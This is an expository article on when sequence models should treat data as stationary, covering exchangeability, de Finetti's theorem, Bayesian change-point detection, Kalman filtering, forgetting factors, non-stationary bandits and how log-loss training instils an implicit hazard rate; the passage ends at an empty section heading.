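# When a sequence model should assume the world is stationary

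## What it means for a sequence to be stationary

A sequence model is a program that takes the items of a sequence so far and gives probabilities for the next one. Language models do this with text, forecasting models do it with sales or temperatures, and a software agent does it at least implicitly whenever it decides whether to try something again. All of them need a way to weight old observations. Every past item is evidence about the next if the source of the data has stayed the same, but if the source has changed, some of those items reflect conditions that no longer hold.

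Suppose an agent has called a search tool twenty times, and calls 7, 16, 18 and 20 failed. The tool failed once in the first fifteen calls and three times in the last five. This may be bad luck. If the tool has always failed about one time in five and the failures happened to cluster, the next call has about a 20% chance of failing. The tool may instead be getting steadily worse. A straight line fitted to the record gives a 50% chance of failure for call 21 and nearly 79% ten calls later, though this is a crude model of a probability because the line eventually passes 100%. Or something may have broken just before call 16. In that case only the last five calls are relevant, and the forecast is 60% for as long as the fault lasts.

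### Priors, posteriors and log loss

The usual way to reason about such a record is Bayesian. *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts* (Ye and Namkoong, 2024) sets out the parts of this approach. The unknown quantity here is the tool's failure rate. The prior is what the predictor assumes about that rate before any data arrive, and the likelihood is the probability of the data at each possible rate. Multiplying the two and rescaling so that the total is one gives the posterior, the updated belief. To forecast the next call, the predictor averages the failure rate over the posterior. If every rate from 0 to 1 was equally plausible at the start and the true rate never changes, four failures in twenty calls give a forecast of 5/22, or about 23%.

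Most modern sequence models contain no explicit failure rate and no explicit prior. Their developers train them on log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. If the next call fails, a model that forecast a 60% chance of failure has a loss of 0.51 (in natural logarithms), and one that forecast 20% has a loss of 1.61. If the call works, the losses are 0.92 and 0.22. In the long run, the forecaster whose probabilities match the true ones has the lowest average loss.

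*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) describes in-context learning as a model seeing a small dataset in its prompt and predicting new points from it without retraining, so its weights stay fixed. Any assumption the model makes about change comes from its training and is already in place before it reads the data.

### Kinds of sequence

Observations are independent if knowing some of them doesn't change the probabilities of the others, as with rolls of a die known to be fair. When they also have the same distribution, statisticians call them i.i.d., for "independent and identically distributed".

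Exchangeability is a weaker condition, requiring only that the data have the same joint probability in every order. Falck and colleagues give the example of a headache drug trial that records whether each of 100 patients is free of symptoms after four hours. By design, the order of the patients carries no information. The results are not independent, because nobody yet knows how well the drug works and each patient's result is evidence about the next one's.

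A process is stationary if its statistical behaviour does not depend on when observation begins. In practice, forecasters check a few summary properties. Duke University's *Stationarity and differencing* lists the mean, the variance and the correlation between values at different times. For example, the length of a queue is stationary in a shop that never closes and where customers arrive at a constant average rate. A long queue now makes a long queue in a minute's time likely, but queue lengths follow much the same pattern from month to month. A stationary series can also have cycles if their length is not fixed, because, as a textbook chapter also called *Stationarity and differencing* explains, nobody can then predict when the peaks will fall.

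A trend is a gradual movement of the level in one direction, as when a battery loses a little capacity every month. In regime switching, the source moves abruptly between distinct states, some of which may return. For example, a server may be healthy at some times and overloaded at others, with a different failure rate in each state. The moment of a switch is called a change point.

People often treat these terms as if they were interchangeable. They come apart in simple cases.

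| Example | Independent | Exchangeable | Stationary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolls of a fair die | yes | yes | yes |
| Urn that gains a ball of whichever colour comes out | no | yes | yes |
| Two-state Markov chain in its long-run balance | no | no | yes |
| Server with hidden good and bad spells and fixed chances of switching, in its long-run balance | no | no | yes |
| Battery with steady decline and independent measurement noise | yes | no | no |
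| Random walk | no | no | no |

An urn starts with one red and one blue ball. Each time someone draws a ball, they put it back with another of the same colour. The first draw is red with probability 1/2, but if it is red, the second is red with probability 2/3, so the draws are not independent. They are still exchangeable, because reordering a sequence of draws doesn't change its probability. For example, red, red, blue has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and so do the other two orders of two reds and a blue.

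In a Markov chain, the next item depends only on the present one. Suppose each day is wet or dry and repeats the previous day's weather with probability 0.9. In the long run half the days are wet, this year and every year, so the chain is stationary. But the order of the days affects a sequence's probability, so the chain is not exchangeable. Two wet days followed by two dry ones have a probability of about 4%, while four alternating days, starting wet, have the same number of wet days but a probability of 0.05%. *De Finetti's Theorem for Markov Chains* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1980) uses a weaker symmetry that such chains do have: two sequences are equally probable if they start in the same state and contain the same number of transitions of each kind. *Exchangeable Processes*, a paper on the same family of theorems, proves that a stationary process is exchangeable if and only if its forecasts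 depend only on how often each outcome has occurred. Forecasts of the wet and dry days also depend on today's weather.

A random walk adds an independent random step to its last value each time. *Notes on the random walk model* (Nau, 2014) gives the best forecast as the last value, with an uncertainty that grows as the square root of the number of steps ahead. Because the spread keeps growing, the walk is not stationary. It is not exchangeable either, since a walk with steps of one unit can take the successive values 1, 2, 3 but not 1, 3, 2. Its steps, however, are i.i.d. and therefore exchangeable. Given the present level, older levels don't help predict the next one, but old steps are as informative as recent ones.

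If a server breaks down and recovers with fixed probabilities, its record can be stationary in the strict sense even though its behaviour today may be nothing like last week's. Strict stationarity allows behaviour to change as long as the rules governing the change stay the same. Machine-learning researchers often use "stationary" more loosely, for a source whose parameters don't change, which is closer to exchangeability.

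### De Finetti's theorem

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti made the link between exchangeability and a fixed source precise. As Cifarelli and Regazzini (1996), in *De Finetti’s Contribution to Probability and Statistics*, tell it, he wanted to describe a phenomenon that one can observe repeatedly under the same conditions, without assuming that an objective probability exists. He argued that this comes down to a judgement that the order of successes and failures does not matter. The theorem, whose general form appears in de Finetti (1937), in *La prévision*, draws out what that judgement commits one to. An infinite exchangeable sequence of 0s and 1s behaves exactly as if someone had picked a rate θ once, at random, and had then generated every item independently at that rate. For n items of which s are 1s, in any particular order,

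P = ∫ θˢ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˢ dQ(θ),

where θ is the long-run share of 1s and Q is the prior over it.

The proof in Imperial College London's *The De Finetti 0-1 Representation Theorem* starts with a sequence of N items, where N is much larger than n, and supposes that the number of 1s among them is known. By exchangeability, every arrangement is equally likely, so the first n items are like balls drawn without replacement from an urn with that many 1s in it. As N grows, removing a few balls has less effect on what remains, and the draws become independent draws at a fixed rate, which is the only thing still uncertain.

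For the urn that gains balls, the theorem's Q is uniform over all rates from 0 to 1, and the formula gives the same 1/12 for two reds and a blue. Someone who sees only the colours therefore can't distinguish this urn, whose contents change at every draw, from a coin with an unknown but constant bias.

This result can fail for finite sequences. If you draw both balls without replacement from an urn with one red and one blue, the two orders are equally likely, but blue is certain to follow red, which no mixture of fixed rates can produce.

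Ye and Namkoong develop the consequence for sequence models: a model whose predictions respect exchangeability is doing Bayesian inference about a fixed source, even if nobody wrote a prior into it. Such a model must also make the same forecast for the search tool whether the three bunched failures came in the last five calls or the first five. This rules out both the gradual decline and the sudden break before any data are observed, and the theorem doesn't establish whether ruling them out is right.

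### Why the record cannot settle the matter

The search tool's data give little evidence about whether the sequence is stationary. If all failure rates are treated as equally plausible beforehand, separately for each side of a break, the record is about seven times as probable under a break just before call 16 as under a constant rate. The posterior probability of such a break is then 7% if its prior probability was 1 in 100, 44% if it was 1 in 10, and 88% if the odds were even. The factor of seven overstates the evidence for a break, because the best location was chosen after seeing the data. A fair comparison spreads the prior over every place where a break could have come, as the algorithms that weigh hypotheses about change do.

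Longer records help with large and lasting changes, but they do not remove the difficulty. Economists encountered it when they tried to determine whether shocks to a series fade or have a permanent effect. A series with a permanent component has a "unit root", and the random walk is the simplest case. Cochrane (1991), in *Pitfalls and Opportunities*, observes that for any such series there is a stationary one arbitrarily close to it. For example, if each value is 0.999 times the previous one plus fresh noise, every shock eventually dies out, so the series is stationary in the long run. But about 90% of a shock remains after 100 steps, so a hundred observations will hardly distinguish this series from a random walk.

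Trends and breaks make it even harder to tell whether a series is stationary. Cochrane recounts that US gross national product looked like a unit-root series when economists compared it with a straight trend line, but looked stationary around the trend once they allowed one break in it during the Great Depression. Their conclusion depended on whether they assumed the trend could break. Mayoral's *integration versus short memory and structural breaks* describes the same confusion between series that wander and series with short memory whose trends suddenly shift.

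Knowledge from outside the sample sometimes settles whether a sequence is stationary. Standard tests on modern interest rates suggest a random walk. Cochrane counters that rates were around 6% in the Middle Ages and around 6% when he wrote, which a random walk would almost never produce over so many centuries.

Even unlimited data can settle only some of these questions, and which ones depends on what the user of a test has ruled out beforehand. Morvai (2011), in *Testing stationary processes for independence*, constructs a test that eventually separates i.i.d. data from every other stationary ergodic process, meaning one whose long-run averages are the same whichever run is observed. But *An impossibility result for process discrimination* (2008) proves that no procedure can reliably decide whether two binary sequences come from the same process if the processes can be any members of a broad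 stationary class. *The impossibility of consistent discrimination between I(0) and I(1) processes* gives a similar negative result for distinguishing stationary-type from random-walk-type series under a common definition of the two.

Bayesian methods have the same problem. *Near Observational Equivalence and Unit Root Processes* (Faust, 1993) shows that for any prior there are others that agree with it about everything observable and yet give arbitrarily different posteriors on whether a unit root is present. Cochrane more or less concludes that the question doesn't matter, because nothing of economic significance can depend on a quantity that nobody can know. That seems right for the unit-root label, because priors that agree about everything observable make the same forecasts. But the three readings of the search tool make different forecasts, so the choice among them matters.

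Those consequences can also depend on how far ahead the model predicts. Cochrane simulated 100-step samples from a slowly reverting stationary series and fitted two simple models, one of the levels and one of the changes. The model of the changes wrongly assumes that the series never returns to its mean, yet its mean squared error was lower one step ahead, at 1.10 against 1.27. Fifty steps ahead, its error was higher, at 71.5 against 47.1. Good next-step predictions are therefore weak evidence that a model's assumption about stationarity is correct.

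Every predictor has a prior about change, even if only implicitly. Counting all twenty calls equally assumes that the tool never changes, and counting only the last five assumes that it changes often.

### Two ways to be wrong

One error is to mistake chance variation for real change. Random data look less even than people expect, and Nau remarks that simulated random walks almost always show interesting-looking patterns. A tool with a constant 20% failure rate will fail at least three times in a given block of five calls only about 6% of the time, but most records of a hundred calls contain such a block. A predictor that estimates the failure rate from only the last five calls will forecast 0% about a third of the time, and its log loss is infinite if the next call then fails.

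The other error is to miss a real change. Nau's forecasts of the dollar–euro exchange rate in August 2009 are a mild example. With ten years of daily data, the 95% interval for the rate four weeks ahead ran from 1.350 to 1.486. With data from January 2008 onwards, it ran from 1.306 to 1.530, because the rate had swung more widely since then. Nau thinks the full sample was probably the wrong one to use. The search tool is a starker example. Suppose it really did break before call 16 and now fails 60% of the time. A predictor that counts every call equally puts the failure rate at 20% five calls after the break, and on average it needs about 65 calls after the break to reach 50%. The last-five predictor catches up within five calls, but its forecasts are erratic when the tool has not changed.

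## How an ideal predictor decides whether the source has changed

Both predictors for the search tool fix the length of their memory before any data arrive. A full Bayesian predictor can instead use Bayesian model averaging, which weights the forecast from each pattern of changes it allows for by that pattern's posterior probability. The length of its memory therefore varies with the data, although the prior still matters a good deal.

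### Counting when nothing changes

The simplest pattern has no changes in it. With a uniform prior over the rate, s ones in n items give a forecast of (s + 1)/(n + 2), which is where the search tool's 5/22 came from. Coding theorists usually prefer the Krichevsky–Trofimov estimate, or KT estimate:

P(next item is 1) = (s + ½)/(n + 1).

For the search tool, the KT estimate of the failure rate is 4.5/21, or about 21%. The rule follows from a prior that puts more weight on rates near 0 and 1 than the uniform prior does. The added half keeps the forecast from ever reaching 0 or 1. After five successful calls, the KT estimate is 8%, whereas the raw average is 0%, which would give an infinite log loss if the next call failed.

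Coding theorists measure log loss in bits, using base-2 logarithms, so predicting a fair coin incurs a loss of one bit per flip. *Partition Tree Weighting* (Veness, White and colleagues, 2012) restates a standard bound on the KT estimate's regret, which is the amount by which its total loss exceeds that of the best fixed rate. Over n items, the regret is at most ½ log₂ n + 1 bits, or about 6 bits for a thousand items and 11 for a million. Having to learn a rate that never changes therefore adds very little loss. But the bound compares the KT estimate only with fixed rates, and if the source changes, even the best fixed rate may predict badly.

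### Averaging over change points

Suppose a coin gives ten heads and then ten tails. If its bias is fixed, and every bias was equally plausible beforehand, the probability of this exact sequence is

∫ θ¹⁰(1 − θ)¹⁰ dθ = 10! × 10!/21! = 1/3,879,876.

Suppose the bias changed after the tenth flip, and the new bias is a fresh draw from the same uniform prior. Each half then has probability ∫ θ¹⁰ dθ = 1/11, so the whole sequence has probability 1/121, about 32,000 times its probability under a constant bias.

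Like the factor of seven for the search tool, this figure overstates the evidence for a change, because a single change could have come in any of 19 places. If each place has a prior probability of 1/19, the odds in favor of a change in the middle over a fixed coin are still more than 1,600 to 1, and including the other 18 places raises them to about 2,070 to 1. Someone who initially gave a change one chance in a thousand would now put it at 67%.

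Strict alternation (heads, tails, heads, tails and so on for twenty flips) gives the opposite result. The fixed-coin model again assigns the sequence a probability of 1/3,879,876, because order doesn't affect the probability under an exchangeable model. If the model instead assumes the bias changes after the tenth flip, each half has five heads and five tails and a probability of 1/2,772. The whole sequence then has a probability of 1/7,683,984, about half that of the fixed coin. The model with a change does worse, even without an added penalty for complexity, because it has to average over a second unknown bias that doesn't improve the fit here.

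Neither a fixed coin nor a single change explains the alternating sequence well. A Markov chain with uniform priors on its two transition probabilities, and an even chance for the first flip, gives that sequence a probability of 1/220. The same chain gives ten heads followed by ten tails a probability of 1/2,200, while the single-change model, averaged over the 19 possible positions of the change, gives about 1/1,875. The odds of 2,070 to 1 are therefore strong evidence against a fixed coin, but the ten heads and ten tails barely distinguish a coin that changed once from a coin that tends to repeat its last result. These two models also forecast the next flip almost identically, at 92% tails after a change in the middle and 91% for the chain. Their later forecasts diverge because the chain will sooner or later go back to heads.

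A source can also change more than once. Twenty coin flips have 19 gaps where a change could occur, so there are 524,288 possible patterns of changes, and each further flip doubles the number. In 1996, the information theorist Frans Willems showed how to avoid tracking every pattern separately. If each segment has its own independent bias, all patterns with the same last change give the same forecast, so the predictor can add their probabilities together. After n items, it needs only about n running totals, one for each possible start of the current segment.

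The Eindhoven group's *Context-Tree Weighting Project* page reports how many extra bits are needed to encode a sequence when the positions of the source's changes are unknown. For a sequence of length T, the first of Willems's two methods uses about log₂ T extra bits per change, which matches a known lower bound and is also the number of bits needed to specify one of T positions. His second method uses at most one and a half times as many bits and needs less computation. For a thousand items, that is about 10 bits per change for the first method and at most 15 for the second, though the difference was negligible in simulations.

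*Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (Genewein, Delétang and colleagues, 2023) sets out a more general guarantee behind these results. The total loss of a Bayesian mixture exceeds that of any hypothesis in it by at most the logarithm of one over that hypothesis's prior probability. If a pattern of changes has a prior of one in a thousand, the mixture's total loss is at most 10 bits higher than if it had assumed that pattern from the start, however long the sequence. The guarantee gives no bound for a pattern with a prior of zero, which is a strong argument for leaving some probability on change even when it seems unlikely.

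### When changes are likely to come

Averaging needs a prior over patterns, and different algorithms use different ones. Partition Tree Weighting, the method of Veness and colleagues, assumes that a sequence has a change at its midpoint with probability 1/2. If it does, each half has a change at its own midpoint with probability 1/2, and so on down to single items. The probability of a sequence of length 2ᵈ then follows from a recursion:

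PTW_d(whole) = ½ KT(whole) + ½ PTW_{d−1}(first half) × PTW_{d−1}(second half).

The first term treats the whole stretch as one segment, and the second splits it. Four items have five allowed patterns, of which the unsplit one has a prior of 1/2 and the other four have 1/8 each. The number of patterns reaches 458,330 at 32 items, but the recursion covers them all in time proportional to n log n and memory proportional to log n.

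The method is fast because it makes a rather artificial assumption about where changes are likely. In a sequence of 256 items, it gives a change after item 128 a prior probability of 1/2, but a change after item 127 a prior probability of only 1/256. Changes at awkward positions also require extra segments. For ten heads followed by ten tails on a tree 32 flips long, a boundary after flip 10 requires further boundaries after flips 8, 12 and 16. Even so, the probability of no change falls from 1/2 to about 0.2% by the end of the twentieth flip. Veness and colleagues prove that, for a sequence of n items, the extra boundaries multiply the number of segments by at most about log₂ n, and that total regret grows in proportion to the number of segments times the square of log n.

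Genewein and colleagues calculate that this prior produces d/2 changes on average, which is four for 256 items, with a long tail of patterns that have many more. They show that this average is sensitive to the probability of a split, which is set to 1/2. At 0.4, the expected number of changes levels off at about two however long the sequence gets, while above 1/2 it grows as a power of the length. They prefer 1/2 because it assumes as little as possible about the number of changes.

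Willems's linear method, which Genewein and colleagues call LIN, allows the source to change at any point. If the current segment is r items long, the chance that it ends there is 1/(2r): one half after the first item, 5% after ten and 0.5% after a hundred. This is the KT estimate applied to changes. After r − 1 chances to change with no change, it gives (0 + ½)/(r − 1 + 1) = 1/(2r). Under this prior most segments are short, and only about 6% last longer than a hundred items, but a segment that has already lasted a long time will probably last much longer. The method's memory use grows linearly with the length of the sequence, and its running time grows with the square of the length.

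Veness and colleagues tried several estimators as components of a file compressor. On a file of geophysical data, the plain KT estimate needed 4.38 bits per byte, a version that gradually discounts old counts needed 4.30, and Partition Tree Weighting needed 4.20. On the text of a book, all three needed about 2.17, within 0.01 of one another. Allowing for change helped most on the non-text files. In tests on artificial binary data, Partition Tree Weighting did best when there were few changes, and a slower method that weights a larger set of patterns did slightly better when there were many. The priors behind these two methods are each optimal only for their own kind of data, which is why Genewein and colleagues used both as yardsticks for trained neural networks.

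### Run length and hazard rate

Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, organise the calculation around the run length, the number of observations since the last change. At each step the run length either grows by one or drops to zero. The probability that it drops is the hazard rate. If g is the length of a segment, then

H(τ) = P(g = τ)/P(g ≥ τ),

the chance that a segment ends at length τ, given that it has lasted that long. If the segments have a geometric distribution with mean λ, the hazard rate is constant at 1/λ, and a long quiet spell makes a change neither more nor less likely.

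The algorithm keeps a probability for each run length and counts of the observations in that run. When a new observation arrives, the algorithm multiplies each run length's probability by the probability that the run's counts had given the observation. It then moves a share 1 − H of each result to the run length one longer and a share H to run length zero. Finally, it rescales the probabilities to sum to one, updates the counts, and averages the forecasts. The work at each step grows with the length of the record, but dropping run lengths with negligible probability keeps the average work per step close to the expected run length. *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013) credits Fearnhead and Liu with deriving the same calculation independently in 2007.

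The effect of the hazard rate becomes clear when tails start to follow the ten heads. The table compares two explanations, a change just before the first tail and no change, with uniform priors on the biases. The second column shows how many times more probable the tails are with the change than without it, and the other columns give the posterior probability of the change at three hazard rates.

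| Tails after ten heads | Evidence for a change | Hazard 1/10 | Hazard 1/100 | Hazard 1/1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 40% | 6% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 26 | 74% | 21% | 3% |
| 3 | 91 | 91% | 48% | 8% |
| 4 | 273 | 97% | 73% | 21% |
| 5 | 728 | 99% | 88% | 42% |
| 6 | 1,768 | 99.5% | 95% | 64% |

The change becomes the better explanation after two tails at the highest hazard rate, four at the middle one and six at the lowest. Cutting the hazard rate by a factor of a hundred delays this point by only four flips, because evidence for such a large change builds up quickly. Before this point, the predictor can average the predictions from both explanations, weighted by how probable each one is. After three tails at a hazard rate of 1/100, counting all thirteen flips gives a 27% chance of another tail, and counting only the three tails gives 80%. The weighted average is about 52%.

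Adams and MacKay applied their method to 4,050 magnetic measurements taken while drilling a well, where layers of rock cause abrupt shifts. The inferred run length dropped to zero at these shifts, and the forecasts immediately became less certain, as they should with so little relevant data. They set λ to 250 measurements for this series and to 1,000 weeks for a record of British coal-mining disasters from 1851 to 1962, assuming both values rather than inferring them from the data. *Bayesian Online Change Point Detection for Baseline Shifts* (2022) also treats λ as a setting that adjusts sensitivity, with a smaller λ giving a higher hazard rate and quicker detection.

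### Drift and returning regimes

Adams and MacKay assume that the source's parameters after a change have nothing to do with those before it. This doesn't hold for a level that drifts, since yesterday's level is then a good guide to today's. The standard tool for drift is the Kalman filter. In its simplest form, it tracks a level that takes a small random step each time, through measurements that add noise of their own. Its update is

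new estimate = old estimate + K × (observation − old estimate),

where K, the gain, is the fraction of each surprise that the filter takes on board. If q is the variance of the steps divided by the variance of the noise, the gain settles at the value between 0 and 1 for which K²/(1 − K) = q. When the typical step is a tenth the size of the noise, q is 0.01 and K is about 0.095. When the two are equal, K is about 0.62. If the level never moves, the gain falls towards zero and the filter ends up as an ordinary average. A random walk measured without noise is the other extreme. There the gain is 1, which gives back the rule that the best forecast is the last value.

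The filter's gain depends only on the two variances, so the estimate moves by the same fraction of the prediction error whether that error is large or small. This works well for steady drift but is slow after a break. With a gain of 0.095, the filter needs seven steps to cover half of a sudden jump. The change-point predictor uses a long history while the source is stable and discards nearly all of it after a few surprising observations. On a drifting source, though, it has to treat smooth movement as a series of small breaks and relearn the level after each one.

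Old data can become useful again when earlier regimes return. A hidden Markov model assumes a fixed set of states, each with its own behaviour, and fixed probabilities of moving between them. The predictor can't observe the state, but it can update a probability for each one. Suppose a coin has one state with 90% heads and another with 10%, and switches between them with probability 0.02 at each flip. After ten heads, one tail raises the probability of the second state to 17%, two to 67% and three to 95%. For a change-point predictor with the same hazard rate and a uniform prior on the new bias, the probability of a change reaches only 11%, 35% and 65%, if the alternative is again no change at all. That predictor also has to learn the new bias from scratch, whereas the hidden Markov model already includes it.

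The right policy is less obvious when regimes recur but are not known in advance. *The Forget-me-not Process*, by Milan, Veness and colleagues, takes a Bayesian approach to this case, dividing the data into segments while building a model of each recurring task. For such a source, it is better to set old observations aside after a change and use them again when their regime returns than to discard them.

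### What forgetting costs

Many systems skip this inference and simply multiply the weight of all old evidence by a discount factor g at each step. The estimate of a coin's bias is then

p̂ = (x₁ + g x₂ + g² x₃ + …)/(1 + g + g² + …),

with the latest flip, x₁, first. The Kalman filter does exactly this once its gain has settled, with g = 1 − K. Exponential discounting is therefore the right answer for one kind of change, namely steady Gaussian drift. A discount factor of 0.88, for instance, suits a level whose random steps are about an eighth the size of the noise. For other sources it is a convenient approximation with one adjustable number, which also makes it a handy summary of how quickly a language model forgets.

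Its price is easiest to see on a fair coin that never changes. Each flip has a variance of 1/4. The squared weights sum to 1/(1 − g²) and the square of the summed weights is 1/(1 − g)², so the variance of the estimate settles at ¼(1 − g)/(1 + g), and its standard deviation at

0.5 × √((1 − g)/(1 + g)).

For g = 0.88 this is about 0.13. The forecaster will routinely put the chance of heads at 37% or 63%, and more data won't help, because old data lose weight as fast as new data arrive. The extra log loss is about 0.05 bits per flip, or about 50 bits over a thousand flips, compared with at most 6 for the KT estimate.

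Never forgetting also has a drawback, because the estimate adjusts slowly after a change. Suppose a coin lands heads 75% of the time for 50 flips and 25% of the time from then on. It takes another 50 flips, on average, for the plain average to fall to 0.5, which is still twice the true rate. If the first phase had lasted 500 flips, it would take another 500. The next table compares the two drawbacks. Its last column again assumes 50 flips at 75% before the change.

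| Discount factor | Effective memory | Standard deviation on a fair coin | Extra bits per flip on a fair coin | Flips after the change until the estimate reaches 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | 8 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 6 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 13 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 0.05 | 0.007 | 25 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.035 | 0.004 | 34 |
| 1 | unlimited | shrinks towards 0 | shrinks towards 0 | 50 |

Log loss measures the harm from both slow adaptation and noisy estimates in bits. Ignoring chance variation in the flips, the plain average loses about 19 bits more than a predictor that knows the true bias during the 50 flips after the change. The forecaster with g = 0.88 would take nearly 400 flips of a fair coin to lose as much through its noisy estimates. Discounting this heavily is much better than never forgetting if large changes come every hundred flips, but a factor much closer to 1 will do better if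 they come once in ten thousand.

A change-point predictor largely avoids this trade-off when changes are abrupt, because it can use a long memory until a change occurs and a short one just after. It requires more computation, plus about 10 bits to locate each change among a thousand possible positions.

### Change that is too fast to track

The more often a source changes, the more a predictor should favour recent data, but only up to a point. *A Definition of Non-Stationary Bandits* (Liu, Kuang and Van Roy, 2023) gives an example where this stops being true. A bandit is a task in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions and observes the reward only of the action it took. In the example, the first action gives a reward 80% of the time. The second has a hidden success rate of either 0 or 1. At each step, with probability q, that rate is redrawn by a fair coin toss.

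If q is small, the latest result of the second action is very informative. If q is 1, the rate is redrawn every time, and the rewards are independent fair coin flips. A bandit is usually called non-stationary if its reward distribution changes over time, but that definition is ambiguous here, because the hidden rate changes constantly while the same rewards can be described by a distribution that stays at 50%. Liu and colleagues resolve this by looking only at the rewards. They call a bandit stationary if the distribution of rewards from a given series of actions doesn't depend on when the agent takes them, so the bandit with q = 1 is stationary. An earlier paper, *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling* (2022), requires the rewards to be exchangeable.

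The distinction affects what an agent should do. After a success with the second action, the chance of another is 1 − q/2, which exceeds the first action's 80% only if q is below 0.4. At any higher value, the second action is never worth taking, however well the agent tracks it. But Liu and colleagues find that several algorithms designed for changing environments choose it with probability at least q/2. These algorithms adapt Thompson sampling, which samples possible rewards from its posterior and takes the action that looks best under that sample. The adapted versions try to learn the current hidden rate even when it is about to be replaced. As q approaches 1, they choose the worse action about half the time and lose 0.15 in reward per step. Ordinary Thompson sampling, applied to the equivalent stationary bandit, never chooses it.

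The same example shows that regret measured against an oracle can be misleading. An oracle that always knew the hidden rate would earn 0.9 per step. With q = 1, no agent without that knowledge can earn more than 0.8, so even the best possible agent appears to lose 0.1 per step forever. This gap comes from information the agent cannot have, so forgetting faster will not reduce it.

Between these extremes, a bandit algorithm must either be given a rate of forgetting or infer one. Veness, Hutter and colleagues (2025) observe in *Partition Tree Weighting for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* that sliding windows and discounting work well when someone knows a good setting for the problem in advance. Their algorithm instead averages over many possible schedules of restarts. They also concede that no method can work for every pattern of changes, because some sources change before an agent can benefit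 from what it has learned.

### What the right assumption depends on

Whether a predictor should treat a source as stationary depends on the hazard rate, the size of the changes, the noise and how harmful each kind of error is. If the predictor knows a coin's old bias and the possible new one, each flip after the change adds, on average, a fixed number of bits of evidence for it. A drop from 75% to 25% heads supplies 0.79 bits per flip, and a rise from 50% to 60% supplies only 0.03. At a hazard rate of 1/100, the odds are 99 to 1 against a change at any particular step, and overcoming them takes about 6.6 bits. The large change therefore becomes more likely than not after 8 or 9 flips, while the small one takes about 230. By then the source has typically changed twice more. A predictor facing changes that small can do little better than use an average over several segments, and it loses little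 accuracy by doing so.

Noise also delays detection. For a level measured with Gaussian noise, the evidence per observation is proportional to the squared change divided by the noise variance. With the same hazard rate, a shift as large as the noise's standard deviation takes about 9 observations to detect. Doubling the standard deviation while the shift stays the same size raises this to about 37.

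Under log loss, a predictor can report the averaged forecast and never has to declare that a change has happened. An agent that must either stay with its present choice or leave it also has to consider how bad each error would be. Suppose that leaving when nothing has changed brings a loss of 1, and staying after a change brings a loss of 9. The agent should then leave as soon as the probability of a change passes 10%. In the example of ten heads with a hazard rate of 1/100, this happens at the second tail. If the losses are swapped, the threshold is 90% and the agent should wait for the sixth tail. Two agents with the same prior and the same data can therefore both be right to act differently.

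An agent's actions also affect what it learns next. A forecaster keeps receiving data whatever it predicts, but an agent that stops using a tool gets no further evidence about it. If the hazard rate is above zero and faults can clear, the chance that the tool is working again rises while the agent isn't using it. Eventually the tool is worth trying again, and how soon also depends on the hazard rate.

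## Why training gives a model an assumption about change

An agent needs a hazard rate to decide when to retry a tool, but nobody sets this rate by hand in a trained network. A small counting exercise shows how the network learns one from training on log loss.

### From log loss to a mixture of sources

Suppose a developer trains a network on a million sequences of fourteen coin flips. Each sequence starts with its own coin, with every bias equally likely. In one sequence in a hundred, a new coin replaces the old one after the tenth flip, and those sequences aren't labelled. About 474 of the million sequences will begin with ten heads followed by three tails. The coin changed in about 227 of these and stayed the same in about 247. The next flip is a tail in about 248 of the 474, or 52%. Training with log loss moves the network's forecast towards that frequency, which is also the Bayesian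 predictor's averaged forecast for a hazard rate of 1/100.

If the coin changes in one training sequence in ten, the best forecast after the same thirteen flips is 75%. The best forecast is 31% if the coin changes in one sequence in a thousand, and 27% if it never changes. The network, the loss function and the flips can be identical in every case.

Genewein and colleagues give the general argument. Let ψ(τ) be the share of training sequences that come from source τ, and τ(x) the probability of sequence x under that source. A randomly chosen training sequence then has probability

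ξ(x) = Σ ψ(τ) τ(x),

which is a Bayesian mixture with ψ as its prior. If the network gives the sequence probability ρ(x), its expected excess log loss over the mixture is

Σ ξ(x) log[ξ(x)/ρ(x)].

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative. Since ln z is at most z − 1, its negative, the sum of ξ(x) ln[ρ(x)/ξ(x)], is at most the sum of ρ(x) − ξ(x), which is zero because both distributions sum to one. Equality requires ρ(x) = ξ(x) for every sequence, so only the mixture has the lowest loss. A sequence's probability is the product of its next-item forecasts, so a network that matches the mixture on whole sequences also matches the mixture's forecast at each step. The network therefore behaves as if it had updated a posterior over the sources, whether or not it computes one.

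The divergence weights each sequence by how often it occurs in training. A network that ignores change and forecasts 27% after the ten heads and three tails has an excess loss of 0.21 bits on the next flip. But few sequences begin that way, so this adds only 0.0001 bits to the average loss per sequence. Training therefore does little to correct forecasts in rare contexts, and nothing to correct them in contexts that never occur.

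### Two conditions, and the need for memory

According to Genewein and colleagues, a network learns the mixture only if some setting of its weights represents it (realizability) and training reaches that setting (convergence). The derivation doesn't guarantee that either condition holds.

A model without memory fails the first condition because its forecast at each position is the same whatever came before. If half the training coins land heads 80% of the time and half land heads 20% of the time, the mixture's forecast starts at 50% and soon moves close to 80% or 20%, depending on the flips. The memoryless model must make the same forecast for both coins, and its best option is 50%. Genewein and colleagues prove that making the model more flexible in other ways doesn't fix this. They extend the argument to models that use only a fixed number of recent items, though a longer window should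 bring the forecasts closer to the mixture's. A network's weights stay fixed during prediction, so its memory of the sequence has to come from its internal state or its access to earlier items.

Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, split the expected squared error of a simplified version of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models, into two parts. The first, the "Bayes gap", is the network's distance from the best possible predictor, and their bound on it shrinks as the training prompts become longer and more numerous. The second is uncertainty about the task itself, which only more data in the prompt can reduce. If the test inputs have a different distribution from the training inputs, the bound on the Bayes gap grows in proportion to the distance between the two distributions.

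The result concerns forecasts within a sequence. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that the result does not imply that training itself is Bayesian updating over the network's weights.

### A prompt as evidence about a hidden concept

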